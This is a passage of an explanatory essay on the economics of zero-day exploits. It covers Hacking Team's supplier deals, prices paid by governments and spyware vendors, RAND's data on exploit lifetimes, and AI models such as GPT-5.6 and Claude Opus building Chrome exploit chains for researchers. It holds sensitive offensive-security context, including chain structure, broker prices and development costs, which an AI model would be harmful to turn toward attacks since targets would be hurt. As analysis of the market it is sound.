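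The terms therefore matter most when the seller knows something the buyer doesn't. A seller might have heard that another researcher had found the same flaw, or might plan to report it to Adobe after selling it. Installments make such a sale much less profitable, so a seller who readily accepts them gives the buyer some reason to think the exploit will last.

Before selling the third exploit, Toropov tried to change the payment terms. He asked for the full price at once and offered a replacement if the flaw was patched within two months. Hacking Team worried that this would leave it without a warranty, and after some miscommunication the two sides settled on payments of 60, 20 and 20 percent. When Adobe patched the flaw, Toropov supplied a replacement anyway.

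Promising a replacement is easy for a seller like Toropov, who had several exploits available and could keep selling the replacement to other customers. The promise is worth less to the buyer than withheld money, because a seller who runs out of exploits or stops answering emails won't provide a replacement.

### Testing before paying

Guo, Hata and Babar designed their auction around the problem that a buyer who inspects an exploit no longer needs to pay for it. Hacking Team and its suppliers had a simpler solution. The seller delivered the exploit, and the buyer tested it for an agreed period and paid if it met the specification.

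Hacking Team had three days to test Toropov's first exploit, while VBI's terms allowed two weeks. Hacking Team offered to fly him to Milan for the test, but he trusted the company and let it test without him. Nothing physically prevented Hacking Team from keeping a copy and declining to pay.

Hacking Team probably dealt honestly with Toropov partly because it was short of suppliers and would have lost access to his later exploits if it had cheated him. Toropov also wanted repeat business, and offered a discount on further purchases as soon as he received his first $20,000. Smeets told Tech Monitor that not every seller will allow a test, and that governments have bought exploits that turned out to be useless. Hacking Team itself appears to have bought a fake Microsoft Office exploit from a company called LEO Impact Security, for an unknown sum.

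Testing protects a buyer only if the specification covers what the buyer needs. Hacking Team found in testing that the Reader exploit did not work on 64-bit Windows 8.1, but Netragard pointed out that the specification had never included any version of Windows 8.1. For another $30,000, the developer offered to add support, and Hacking Team does not seem to have accepted.

A careful seller has to describe an exploit in enough detail to attract a buyer, but not enough for anyone to rediscover the flaw. VBI's catalog gave the name and version of each vulnerable program and the access an attacker needed. Those details reveal little about a huge program like Flash, where everyone expects more flaws. But *Vulnerabilities Brokerage International's zero-day portfolio* (Tsyrklevich, 2015) argues that some of the programs in the catalog were small enough for a researcher to search once he knew they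 contained a flaw.

A buyer who learns who wrote an exploit can bypass the broker and deal with that person directly. Netragard did not have to disclose its developers' names to Hacking Team, and its contract barred Hacking Team from soliciting them for a year after the contract ended.

### What exclusivity was worth

Hacking Team had learned the risk of sharing as a customer of VUPEN, whose exploits came with a standard piece of attack code that several customers used. Kaspersky published a report in which it claimed to track one attacker by that code, but it had mixed together several VUPEN customers, including Hacking Team. Hacking Team's chief technology officer also claimed that VUPEN deliberately exposed the flaws it sold after a set period to keep the market active, which would have put customers still using them at risk.

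The sellers charged very different amounts for exclusivity. Toropov wanted about three times his non-exclusive price, which would put his first Flash exploit at around $135,000. VBI offered an exploit for the Firefox browser at $105,000 exclusive and $84,000 non-exclusive, a premium of only 25 percent. (Hacking Team took so long to decide that VBI sold it to somebody else.)

The formula assumes that a buyer pays for exclusivity only to keep an exploit secret. With a discount rate of 10 percent and an exclusive exploit that lasts two years on average, a 25 percent premium is justified if sharing would cut that life to about 18 months, which seems plausible. To justify Toropov's threefold price, sharing would have to cut it to about seven months. His first two Flash exploits each lasted at least 17 months after Hacking Team bought them, even though he was free to sell them to others. Two exploits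 are weak evidence, but they suggest that most of his premium was for something other than secrecy.

The more likely explanation is lost sales, since a seller who agrees to exclusivity gives up every other customer. Tsyrklevich takes the size of Toropov's premium as a sign that Toropov often resold his exploits. Three times the non-exclusive price is roughly what he would ask if he expected three buyers. Tsyrklevich warns that the resale prospects of Flash and Firefox exploits are hard to compare, so VBI's smaller premium may mean only that it expected fewer buyers for a Firefox exploit. Netragard insisted on exclusivity when the buyer was a software maker, whose fix would end all other sales.

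Hacking Team may also have had less use for exclusivity than most buyers, because it passed its exploits on to so many agencies that being the only buyer would not have kept the number of users small. A promise of exclusivity is also hard to check, and Smeets said that a buyer "can never know for sure" that the seller has kept it.

The leak showed how much a shared exploit's secrecy depends on its least careful holder. Adobe patched the second Flash flaw on July 8, three days after the data appeared, but criminals had already begun adding the exploit to their kits, according to Trend Micro's *The Hacking Team Leak, Zero-Days, Patches, and More Zero-Days*. The flaw behind Toropov's free replacement came to light a few days later. Any other customer who had bought those exploits lost them too, because of a break-in at a company they may not have heard of.

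The emails may also have led to the discovery of an exploit that Hacking Team never bought. Toropov had offered it one for Silverlight, Microsoft's rival to Flash. The offer prompted Kaspersky to start looking for the exploit, according to Dark Reading's *Kaspersky Caught Scent Of Silverlight Zero-Day In Hacking Team Breach* (2016). Kaspersky's researchers wrote a detection rule based on an older Silverlight exploit that Toropov had published, and in November 2015 one of Kaspersky's detections caught an unknown exploit on a customer's computer. Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2016. Kaspersky could not prove that the exploit was Toropov's, though some of the exploit's error messages resembled his.

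### The price of a month's access

Hacking Team paid Toropov at most $124,000. For that it had a working Flash exploit for a little over 20 months, from October 2013 until the leak, at about $6,000 a month. The Reader exploit lasted about 11 months and cost roughly $7,300 a month. The monthly cost depended heavily on luck. The second Flash exploit cost about $2,200 a month, while the third and its replacement together cost about $14,000 a month because the leak cut the replacement short.

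Nobody knew those lifetimes when they agreed on the prices, and the installments covered only the first two to four months, so the buyer carried the risk for most of an exploit's actual life. The terms did guarantee that a buyer who paid the full price got a minimum period of access, and that the seller would share the loss if the exploit failed sooner.

Hacking Team sold to dozens of governments, so a working exploit was probably worth far more to it than $6,000 a month. The price depended more on the available alternatives than on that value. In March 2015 Netragard offered a Flash exploit called REDSHIFT, which included a sandbox escape, for $105,000. Hacking Team considered it for a customer in Luxembourg but bought Toropov's third exploit instead, presumably because it cost less than half as much and also worked on Macs.

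It may have helped that Hacking Team was about to get a sandbox escape of its own. In 2014 the company went to a security conference in Singapore to recruit researchers directly, because it believed that vendors like VUPEN bought most of their exploits and passed on the cost. It hired Eugene Ching, who already had a proof of concept for a Windows flaw, on a one-year contract worth about $60,000. In April 2015 he was ready to deliver an exploit built to escape the sandboxes of Chrome and Internet Explorer, and earned a bonus of about $20,000. The $80,000 total is a rare direct measure of what it cost to develop an exploit instead of buying one, and is not far below the $95,000 that VBI had accepted for a similar exploit.

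That route was less dependable than Ching's success suggests. Hacking Team also paid the Italian researcher Rosario Valotta €3,500 a month to find browser flaws with automated testing, until he ended the contract in January 2014. He found many crashes, but few looked exploitable. Microsoft patched one promising flaw in Internet Explorer within a week of its discovery. Hacking Team spent months trying to turn another promising flaw, in Firefox, into a working exploit, but failed. VUPEN later used the same flaw to win at Pwn2Own.

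## What governments have paid

Hacking Team bought exploits to pass on to its customers. Government agencies that buy exploits for their own use almost never disclose the price. The few public prices come from a seller who wrote about his sale, a leaked budget, news reports about one iPhone, and the prosecution of a man who sold his employer's exploits to a Russian broker. Leaked spyware price lists also show how governments pay for access when they don't buy the exploits themselves.

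### Charlie Miller's Linux exploit

In 2005 Charlie Miller, a security researcher who had worked for five years at the National Security Agency (NSA), found a remotely exploitable flaw in a common Linux daemon, a program that runs in the background. *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) describes his attempt to sell an exploit for it.

Miller first had to settle a long dispute with the NSA over whether the flaw was classified. When he won, in July 2006, a friend with government contacts offered the exploit to several agencies in return for 10 percent of the price. One organization offered $10,000. Miller asked another for $80,000, and it agreed so quickly that he suspected he had asked for too little. The second buyer was willing to pay at least eight times as much as the first for the same exploit.

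The higher offer required the exploit to work on a particular version of Linux, which it did not yet do. Miller handed it over on August 11 so that the buyer could try to adapt it. Two weeks later the buyer was still undecided, and Miller had received nothing for the exploit. He posted a hash of it, a short string computed from the file, on a public mailing list, hidden in a bogus message about something else. The hash revealed nothing about the exploit's contents. It would have let him prove later that he had the exploit first, but it would not have got him paid.

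A few days after that he accepted $50,000, whether or not the exploit worked on the version the buyer wanted, and the money arrived in September. He gave up a possible $30,000 more to avoid the risk that it would not work. Leaving aside the risk of delay, the certain $50,000 was the better deal only if the exploit had less than a 62.5 percent chance of meeting the condition. Delay was also risky, because someone else could have published the flaw at any time. The buyer must have had some other use for the exploit, or been fairly confident of adapting it, to pay that much without the condition.

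Miller puts the popularity of the program first among 12 factors that he thinks affect price, though he says the list is partly speculation. In his own sale, the price depended on whether the exploit worked on one version of Linux. That would make sense if the buyer had particular computers in mind.

He had very little information when he named his price. The estimates he collected ranged from $500, Mozilla's bounty, to the $200,000 to $250,000 that a government official told him some people paid for some exploits. He concluded that a flaw in Internet Explorer might fairly sell for anything between $5,000 and $250,000. He thought his own price could have been wrong by "a factor of ten or more". Ten times $50,000 is twice the highest figure he had found, so the remark is better evidence of his uncertainty than of the exploit's value. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities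 and Exploits* reports that the broker Netragard's sales to American government buyers in that period averaged $17,000 to $18,000, and that one sale was for $200,000.

His second attempt failed. In January 2007 an acquaintance asked him to help sell an exploit for Microsoft PowerPoint. Miller guessed that it might be worth $50,000 to the government or $20,000 to a company. Although PowerPoint had an enormous number of users, the offers were as low as $5,000. He settled on $12,000 from a foreign security company that had first offered $8,000, then learned that Microsoft had already patched the flaw, 24 days after his acquaintance found it.

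### The NSA's $25.1 million

In August 2013, the *Washington Post* reported on the secret American intelligence budget that Edward Snowden had leaked. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* records that the 2013 budget set aside $25.1 million for the NSA's "covert purchases of software vulnerabilities".

The budget is a total with no count of exploits, so it does not give a price for each. The compilation estimates that the money would have bought 100 to 600 exploits at $40,000 to $250,000 each. The highest price matches a 2012 sale, in which a broker known as the Grugq sold an iOS exploit to an American government contractor for $250,000 and kept 15 percent. Subscriptions give another estimate. In 2011 the American company Endgame was selling a package of 25 zero-days a year for $2.5 million, or $100,000 each. Ten such packages would have used almost the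 whole budget and supplied 250 exploits. But a subscriber shares its exploits with the seller's other customers, so $100,000 would be too low for exclusive access.

A contract released under freedom of information law shows that in 2012 the NSA bought a 12-month subscription to exploits from VUPEN, the French company that also supplied Hacking Team. The agency blacked out the price. It is also not known how much of the $25.1 million the agency spent, or how much went on flaws that still needed work before anyone could use them.

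The figure also leaves out exploits that the NSA's own staff found. An agency that can develop exploits itself can replace many of them at low cost, and will buy only when a seller is cheaper or faster, or has something the agency lacks. Its purchases are therefore a poor guide to how much it values access.

### One iPhone in San Bernardino

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone 5C that one of them had used but could not unlock it, and feared that repeated wrong passcode guesses would erase the data. In February 2016 a court ordered Apple to write software that would remove this protection, and Apple fought the order. The Justice Department dropped the case the next month, after someone else had found a way to unlock the phone.

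The FBI paid Azimuth Security, Mark Dowd's company, $900,000 to unlock the San Bernardino shooter's iPhone, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*, which relies on the *Washington Post*'s reporting from 2021. Earlier estimates were higher. In April 2016, James Comey, then the FBI's director, said the bureau had paid more than he would earn in the seven years and four months left in his term, which reporters calculated from his salary as at least $1.3 million. Either Comey overstated the price by about $400,000, or the lower figure leaves out part of the cost. Senator Dianne Feinstein also gave the figure as $900,000 at a hearing in 2017, which makes the first explanation more likely.

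The FBI wanted the contents of a single phone and could use the exploit at once, so the discount rate and the exploit's expected life mattered little. The formula therefore reduces to the smaller of *b*, the benefit from that one phone, and *C*, the cost of the next best route. Nobody knew what was on the phone, but it might have identified accomplices. The next best route was a lawsuit against Apple, one of the world's richest companies, which might have lasted years and ended in a loss for the government. Both terms were large, and neither depended on how many people owned an iPhone 5C.

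At the end of 2015, Zerodium was offering $500,000 for an exploit chain that could take over an iPhone remotely. The FBI paid almost twice that for an exploit that required having the phone in hand, which normally makes an exploit much less valuable. The FBI could in principle have used it again on other phones of the same model, though it would have come across fewer of them each year.

Unlocking phones soon became far cheaper. By 2018 the Israeli company Cellebrite charged police $1,500 to unlock a phone, and its American rival Grayshift sold a box that could unlock 300 phones for $15,000, or $50 each, according to the same compilation. At Cellebrite's rate, $900,000 would have unlocked 600 phones. The comparison is loose, because the services did not cover every model. The companies could also spread the cost of an exploit over hundreds of police forces, while the FBI in March 2016 was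 a single customer that needed access quickly.

### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

Azimuth later became part of Trenchant, a unit of the defense contractor L3Harris that sells exploits to the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Between April 2022 and August 2025, Peter Williams, an Australian who became Trenchant's general manager, stole at least eight of its exploit components and sold them to Operation Zero, the Russian broker that later advertised up to $20 million for phone exploits.

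The contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and Williams received $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The maximum works out to $500,000 per component, about three times what he was paid. The contracts combined a payment for the initial sale with further payments for support. *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, on Kim Zetter's news site Zero Day, describes the first deal, which Williams made under the name John Taylor. He signed for about $240,000, with more due once Operation Zero confirmed that the exploit worked, and again if he supplied updates.

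Some of the unpaid $2.7 million was probably for support he never had the chance to provide, so Operation Zero did not necessarily cheat him. A buyer who pays for support gets a lower *h*, because an exploit lasts longer when its author keeps adapting it to new versions of the software.

The first contract also casts doubt on the idea that brokers always pay much less than they advertise. Until September 2023, Operation Zero's published maximum for a phone chain was $200,000. If that was already its maximum in April 2022, it paid an anonymous stranger more for one component than it publicly offered for a whole chain. Zelenyuk's claim that brokers' public lists lagged behind real prices may have been true of Operation Zero's list.

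Trenchant appears to have lost much more than Williams received, though the size of the loss is uncertain. When Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025, the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* quoted the U.S. Attorney as saying that he had caused more than $35 million in losses, and an FBI official as saying that he had stolen and resold $35 million of trade secrets. In February 2026 the Justice Department said that Williams had admitted the $35 million loss.

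Zero Day reports that the $35 million figure came from Williams, who told FBI agents he believed just two of the eight tools were worth about that much. Prosecutors then used the figure against him, and officials presented it as the loss from all eight. Williams ran the company and should have known its prices, but he was giving investigators an estimate, not reporting a sale.

If his estimate is right, each of those two tools was worth $17.5 million to Trenchant, 35 times the most that Operation Zero promised per component. Much of the gap could be because Trenchant was selling and Operation Zero was buying. Trenchant could sell a tool to agencies in several countries and keep earning from it until the flaw was fixed. Operation Zero was buying from an unknown person who might have been selling to others, and Trenchant's customers were already using the same exploits, which made discovery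 more likely. Williams's lawyer also told the court that he had sold only the products he thought "least likely to create harm", which may not have been the most valuable.

The Treasury found that Operation Zero had sold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* reports that Williams kept selling after he learned that another broker, in South Korea, was using code he had sold. Each resale increased the risk of exposure for the agencies that had paid Trenchant.

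On February 24, 2026, a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release, and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million. Prosecutors asked for $35 million in restitution. In May the court ordered him to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million, on top of $1.3 million it had already ordered, Zero Day reports. The companies gave the court documents about their losses that may be the best existing evidence of what Western agencies pay for exploits. The documents are sealed, and the court canceled the closed hearing where both sides were to argue over them.

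Another weakness of criminal cases as evidence is that they reveal the prices of sales that went wrong, often because the exploits were stolen, and a thief has few buyers to choose from. Trenchant's ordinary sales have never come to court.

The United States sanctioned Operation Zero on the day of the sentence. OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026), a notice from the Treasury office that administers sanctions, names Zelenyuk, his company under its legal name, Matrix LLC, and a Dubai company linked to him, Special Technology Services. The State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) suggests that he set up the Dubai company partly to get around sanctions on Russian banks. The department also imposed its own penalties under a law against the theft of American trade secrets. The measures freeze any property the targets have in the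 United States and generally forbid Americans to do business with them.

OFAC also named Advance Security Solutions, the new Emirati company that had advertised $20 million for tools to hack any smartphone. It linked the company to Azizjon Mamashoyev, an Uzbek national, and linked Mamashoyev to Zelenyuk. If OFAC is right, the two public offers of $20 million came from connected people and are weaker evidence of competition between buyers than they seemed.

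Sanctions increase sellers' legal risk, which the formula leaves out. A researcher in the United States who might once have sold to Operation Zero now risks penalties, and would presumably want a higher price or sell to someone else. Sellers in Russia have less reason to worry about these penalties.

### Spyware priced by the phone

Many governments buy spyware instead of buying exploits themselves. The vendor supplies the exploits, replaces them when they stop working, and commonly charges by the number of people the customer wants to watch. NSO's 2016 price list, reproduced in *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*, included a $500,000 installation fee and a $650,000 charge for the first ten iPhones or Android phones, and customers could add more phones. The table shows the total a customer would have paid.

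| Phones | Total price | Average per phone | Price of each added phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.15 million | $115,000 | – |
| 20 | $1.30 million | $65,000 | $15,000 |
| 30 | $1.40 million | $46,700 | $12,500 |
| 60 | $1.65 million | $27,500 | $10,000 |
| 110 | $1.95 million | $17,700 | $8,000 |

Infecting one more phone with an exploit it already had would have cost NSO very little money and only slightly raised the risk of detection. The $8,000 to $15,000 for each extra phone is better understood as a way of charging customers according to their *n*. An agency with 100 suspects gets more out of the same software than an agency with ten, so NSO charged it more. The price did not depend on the number of phones in the world. NSO even charged $300,000, nearly half its price for ten iPhones, for ten phones running Symbian, an operating system that had almost disappeared by 2016.

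The German-British company Gamma priced its FinFisher spyware similarly. The compilation lists a 2011 price of €100,000 for the central system with up to ten targets, and €1,950 for each computer the customer infected.

Intellexa, which sells the Predator spyware, priced a package called Nova Suite at €8 million in a document dated July 14, 2022, according to Dark Reading's *Receipt for €8M iOS Zero-Day Sale Pops Up on Dark Web* (2022). The package covered Android phones and iPhones, needed one click from the victim, and included a "magazine" of 100 infections, analysis of the stolen data, and a year's warranty. That works out at €80,000 per infection. The warranty presumably obliged Intellexa to supply a new exploit if Apple or Google fixed the old one, so the vendor bore the risk of a patch for that year. Dark Reading treats the document as a bill of sale, but the buyer is unknown and it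 could equally be a proposal that nobody accepted.

Other Intellexa documents give prices for specific capabilities. According to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*, the company charged about €9,000 for each successful infection, €1.2 million extra to cover five more countries, and €3 million for spyware that stays on the phone after a restart. An agency with only domestic targets has no reason to pay for the five countries, however many phones they contain. The compilation also lists a €16 million offer that allowed unlimited infections but surveillance of only ten phones at a time. It attributes that offer to Intellexa and lists an almost identical one from Candiru, another Israeli vendor, so it may have counted one document twice.

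What governments pay can differ widely from the asking prices in leaked vendor lists. In 2017 NSO sold its Pegasus spyware to Saudi Arabia for $55 million, according to a press report rated only moderately reliable in the compilation. At the 2016 list's lowest rate, that would have covered more than 6,000 phones, so it is more likely that NSO was selling a more powerful version or charging a rich customer more. Resellers may also keep part of what a government pays. In Ghana, a reseller bought Pegasus from NSO for $5.5 million and charged the government $8 million. A court later jailed three former officials over the deal.

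Leaks also come from companies that failed to protect their files, so they contain more about Hacking Team and Gamma than about suppliers like Trenchant. Hacking Team's invoices show how a vendor with many customers can recover the cost of an exploit. The compilation includes a 2012 charge to Egypt of €58,000 (about $73,000) for access to the company's exploit portal, which was more than Hacking Team paid Toropov for any of his Flash exploits.

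The governments that paid the most for spyware may be those with the fewest alternatives. Mexico disclosed that its agencies had spent $61 million on Pegasus under 31 contracts, and the reported Saudi price was more than twice the NSA's entire 2013 budget for buying vulnerabilities. The NSA almost certainly had more targets than either country, but it could build much of what it needed. A government that cannot do that has to pay close to what the access is worth to it.

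## How long software exploits last, and what AI bug-finding has changed

Intellexa's one-year warranty and Toropov's free replacement both depended on how long an exploit would last. The best-known public evidence is RAND's 2017 study of a private exploit collection, with data up to March 2016. AI models have since become good at finding software flaws, which could shorten an exploit's life, make it cheaper to replace, or both.

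### RAND's private collection

Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits from a research group, which they call BUSBY to protect its identity. The records cover 2002 to 2016 and leave out another 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share. Some BUSBY researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of the group's products.

For each exploit, three analysts looked for the dates when someone found the flaw and judged it worth writing an exploit for, when the exploit first worked reliably, and when an outsider made the flaw public. They spent 30 to 45 minutes per flaw searching the web and public databases for signs that others knew of it. They rarely had permission to run the exploit against the latest version of the product. Only 127 exploits had dates complete enough to analyze how long they lasted.

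Exploits lasted 6.9 years on average after the flaw was discovered, with a plausible range of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter lasted no more than about 18 months, and a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. If exploits were lost at a constant rate of 0.145 a year, the first quarter would be gone after two years, so early losses are somewhat more common than the formula assumes. BASIC, a British security think tank, points out in a critique of the study that the median life was only 5.07 years.

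Buyers should expect an exploit to be useful for less time than these figures suggest. BASIC criticizes the figures for counting from when somebody finds the flaw, before there is an exploit to use. Ablon and Bogart also count a flaw as dead only when it becomes public. Programmers sometimes unknowingly remove a flaw when they rewrite code. The study treats such flaws as partly alive because the exploit still works on older versions, but an agency whose target runs the newest version has lost its access.

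The vulnerabilities that BUSBY bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. Hacking Team's Flash and Reader exploits also all lasted less than two years. Lifespan has a large effect on price. If access is worth $1 million a year and the discount rate is 10 percent, an exploit with an average life of 6.9 years is worth about $4.1 million, and one that averages 1.4 years is worth about $1.2 million. Purchased exploits may have shorter lives because some sellers supply several customers and others sell exploits they expect to lose soon. Ablon and Bogart suggest that groups that want long-lived exploits may do better to develop their own.

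Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic of a flaw that predicted its life. Severe flaws did not die sooner than minor ones, and neither did flaws in more widely available programs, as The Intercept (2017) noted. If that is right, an exploit for a popular program offers more possible targets without having a shorter life. But few of the exploits had died by 2016, and they warn that they may have had too little data to detect a real difference.

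The time it took to write an exploit did not predict how long it lasted either. The median development time was 22 days, with a range of one to 955. BUSBY's developers finished 71 percent of the exploits within a month and almost a third within a week, while a tenth took more than 90 days. A buyer who pays extra for an exploit that was hard to build therefore does not get one that lasts longer, at least in this collection.

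### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

Ablon and Bogart estimate that outsiders find and publish about 5.7 percent of a stock of zero-days within a year. The share rises with the length of the period, from 0.87 percent at the median over 90 days to 40 percent when they treated all 14 years as a single period.

The 5.7 percent figure does not fit well with an average life of 6.9 years, which implies a rate of 0.145 a year. If that rate is constant, about 13.5 percent of exploits should die each year. Part of the gap may arise because the 5.7 percent figure is a median of yearly shares that varied widely, and because the lifetime analysis used only exploits with complete dates. A buyer would be safer assuming the higher rate.

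*Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in software including Chrome, Firefox and Android and reached a higher estimate. It concluded that 15 to 20 percent of flaws are found independently at least twice within a year. Herr and Ablon discussed such "bug collisions" on a panel at the Black Hat security conference that summer, recorded in Herr, Ablon and colleagues' *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017).

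The two estimates measure different things. Herr, Schneier and Morris used flaws that people had reported to software makers. People who report flaws often search the same products with the same tools, so they tend to find the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart estimated how often the public found flaws that one private group had kept secret. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups look for different flaws than public researchers do and use different methods. For example, fuzzing, which automatically tests a program with many unusual inputs, often finds different flaws than a person reading the code.

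Neither estimate shows how often a rival intelligence agency finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about the RAND study and suggests that RAND's measure might overstate the risk. The measure might also understate the risk, because a secret discovery leaves no public record. BASIC thinks 5.7 percent is too low because it leaves out important third parties that work on the same platforms.

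The disagreement has a modest effect on price. A 15 to 20 percent chance of rediscovery each year corresponds to an *h* of 0.16 to 0.22, compared with 0.145 from RAND's lifetimes. The exploit that was worth $4.1 million would then be worth $3.1 million to $3.8 million. The difference between BUSBY's own exploits and the ones it bought was much larger.

### What an exploit is worth after a patch

Coruna kept some of its value for years after the patches, which the formula leaves out. One more term, *u*, the yearly rate at which targets install the fix, can account for late updaters:

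**V = (n × b / (r + h)) × (1 + h / (r + u))**

The first part is the value before the patch, as in the original formula. The second part adds the value of targets that are still vulnerable afterwards. Replacement cost still sets an upper limit.

The police agency's exploit in the earlier example was worth $2 million before a patch. The extra value after the patch is about $15,000 if the agency's targets take a week on average to update, and about $1.3 million if they take two years.

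Chrome is patched relatively quickly. According to TweakTown, Google moved the browser to a two-week cycle for major releases in 2026 and is testing two security updates a week, to give attackers less time to study each fix. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), the notes to a July update, says the company may hide the details of bugs until most users have the fix. But an update takes effect only when the user restarts the browser.

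Other programs that contain a copy of Chrome's code update much more slowly. *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit*, by a researcher at the security company Hacktron, reports that on his own computer the chat program Discord was running Chrome version 138, nine major versions behind, and Slack was running version 132.

The researcher then had Anthropic's Claude Opus write an exploit for Discord, using a flaw that Google had already fixed in Chrome. It took a week, $2,283 in AI charges and about 20 hours of his time. An attacker would still have needed another flaw, in Discord's website, to deliver it. Three months later, according to Hacktron's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra used public fixes to write an exploit for a recent version of Chrome in three days. That exploit took over the part of the browser that displays web pages, which is only the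 first stage of a full exploit chain.

Other tests show models improving at this work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* (2026) describes ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting a flaw it is given. Anthropic's Mythos scored markedly higher than GPT-5.5. Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounty programs for other companies, developed the test with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University.

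An exploit's price falls once the flaw is patched, even if many targets remain vulnerable, because n-days (exploits for patched flaws) are cheap. Any skilled reader can see from the fix where the flaw was, so a buyer can get a substitute from somebody else, or increasingly from a model. In July 2026, the security company Searchlight Cyber delayed publishing details of a WordPress flaw over a weekend so that website owners could update. During that weekend, the security companies Hacktron and Calif independently reproduced the whole exploit.

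Criminal prices show a similar drop, though for different products. CNews' *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти* (2026) reports that BI.ZONE, a Russian security company, found exploits for known flaws in web applications selling for $500 to $10,000. Zero-days for corporate equipment, and those that let an attacker run code remotely or gain more control of a computer, started at $50,000 and could cost $100,000 or more.

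### A Chrome chain in six days

In August 2026, XBOW, a company that sells AI-driven security testing, built a full exploit chain for Chrome on Windows in six days. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public. Victims would only have had to load a web page. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) describes how the chain worked and what it cost.

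Chrome runs the code of web pages inside two sandboxes, one within the other. The chain needed three flaws to get through both:

- A flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine gave the attacker control of memory inside the inner sandbox.
- A flaw in the code that reads animated images let the attacker break out of the inner sandbox.
- A flaw in the program that handles Chrome's crashes, which runs outside the sandboxes, let the attacker run code on the computer.

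XBOW's AI agents searched Chrome's source code, tested ideas and wrote first drafts of the exploit. The researchers chose what to attack, challenged the agents' results and decided which flaws to combine. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who built the exploit chain with the agents, said it took a good deal of human expertise and judgment, according to Playtech's *Un AI a ajutat cercetătorii să „spargă” Chrome în șase zile*. Google already knew about one of the flaws, so XBOW replaced it with one of its backups.

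The AI charges for the six days were about $40,000, by XBOW's own count. That excludes months of earlier work. The company had set itself the challenge in January, and its first Chrome chain took two months. Dolan-Gavitt estimated that before AI models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months. At the salary of $150,000 a year that Ablon and Bogart assumed, the team's pay alone would have been $300,000 to $450,000.

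Google paid XBOW $250,000, its highest reward for a Chrome chain. On these figures, a team without AI would have lost money by building a chain for the reward, while XBOW made a profit on the six days it spent. The comparison depends on an estimate from a company that benefits from looking fast. But Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* (2026) also describes an AI-assisted Chrome chain, which combined five flaws, took three months of part-time work and earned $117,000 in rewards.

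### Why makers pay less than brokers

Crowdfense offered up to $1.5 million for a full exploit chain in desktop Chrome, six times what Google paid XBOW. According to Playtech, XBOW estimated that its chain could reach about a billion people using Chrome on Windows. Google's reward was therefore about $0.00025 per user.

Some of the gap reflects the difference between an advertised maximum and an actual payment, but broker lists can also understate prices. One research firm told Ablon and Bogart that it charged three to five times Zerodium's list prices.

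XBOW demonstrated its exploit with a web page that opened the Windows calculator, according to IlSoftware.it's *Chrome violato in 6 giorni con l'AI* (2026). A broker's customers would have needed a version that was harder to detect and more durable. A seller to Google can also discuss the work publicly, and for XBOW the publicity may have been worth as much as the reward.

An agency needs only one working chain, while Google has to find and fix as many flaws as it can, because any that remain could be part of the next chain. A single Chrome update in July 2026 contained 370 security fixes. Paying $250,000 for each would have cost $92.5 million, more than five times what Google paid in bounties for all its products in 2025. Most of those flaws were far short of a full chain, and Google's own staff found at least some of them, but the calculation shows why a maker can't match a broker's price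 for every report.

Ablon and Bogart also argue that fixing one flaw gives users only modest protection if the software contains so many that an attacker can usually find another. The maker then gets little for its money, even though the same flaw is worth a lot to an agency.

In October 2025 Apple doubled its highest standard reward to $2 million, for chains comparable to those used in commercial spyware, and said bonuses could take a payment above $5 million. Crowdfense was offering $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone chain, so Apple's standard reward was 29 to 40 percent of the broker's price, compared with 17 percent for Google and Chrome. Apple probably expects very few such reports, so it can afford a high reward. With bonuses, its highest payments are close to a broker's, and researchers take much less legal risk by reporting to Apple than by selling to a broker.

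### Are exploits losing their value?

Security researchers disagree about what AI will do to exploit prices. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) argues that a new exploit for heavily scanned software is now a "half-day" rather than a true zero-day. The software's maker still doesn't know about the flaw, but AI models examine the software so intensively that buyers have to assume the exploit will stop working sooner. d'Antoine also writes that many of the best exploit developers now work for AI companies, where they train models on the most popular targets.

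Half-days also make it harder for buyers to plan. A customer may believe AI will soon give it all the exploits it needs, or may find that a rival has the same exploit. A seller who uses somebody else's AI model to find a flaw risks exposing it to the model's owner. d'Antoine does not claim that half-days are worthless, and she expects the market could swing quickly between too many exploits and too few. She works for Margin Research, a New York security firm, and writes as part of the offensive trade. She describes how the market might work but gives no measured lifetimes.

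In the formula, a half-day has a higher *h* and possibly a lower replacement cost, both of which reduce the price. RAND found no sign that exploits for widely available programs died sooner, but its data end before AI models could find flaws on this scale.

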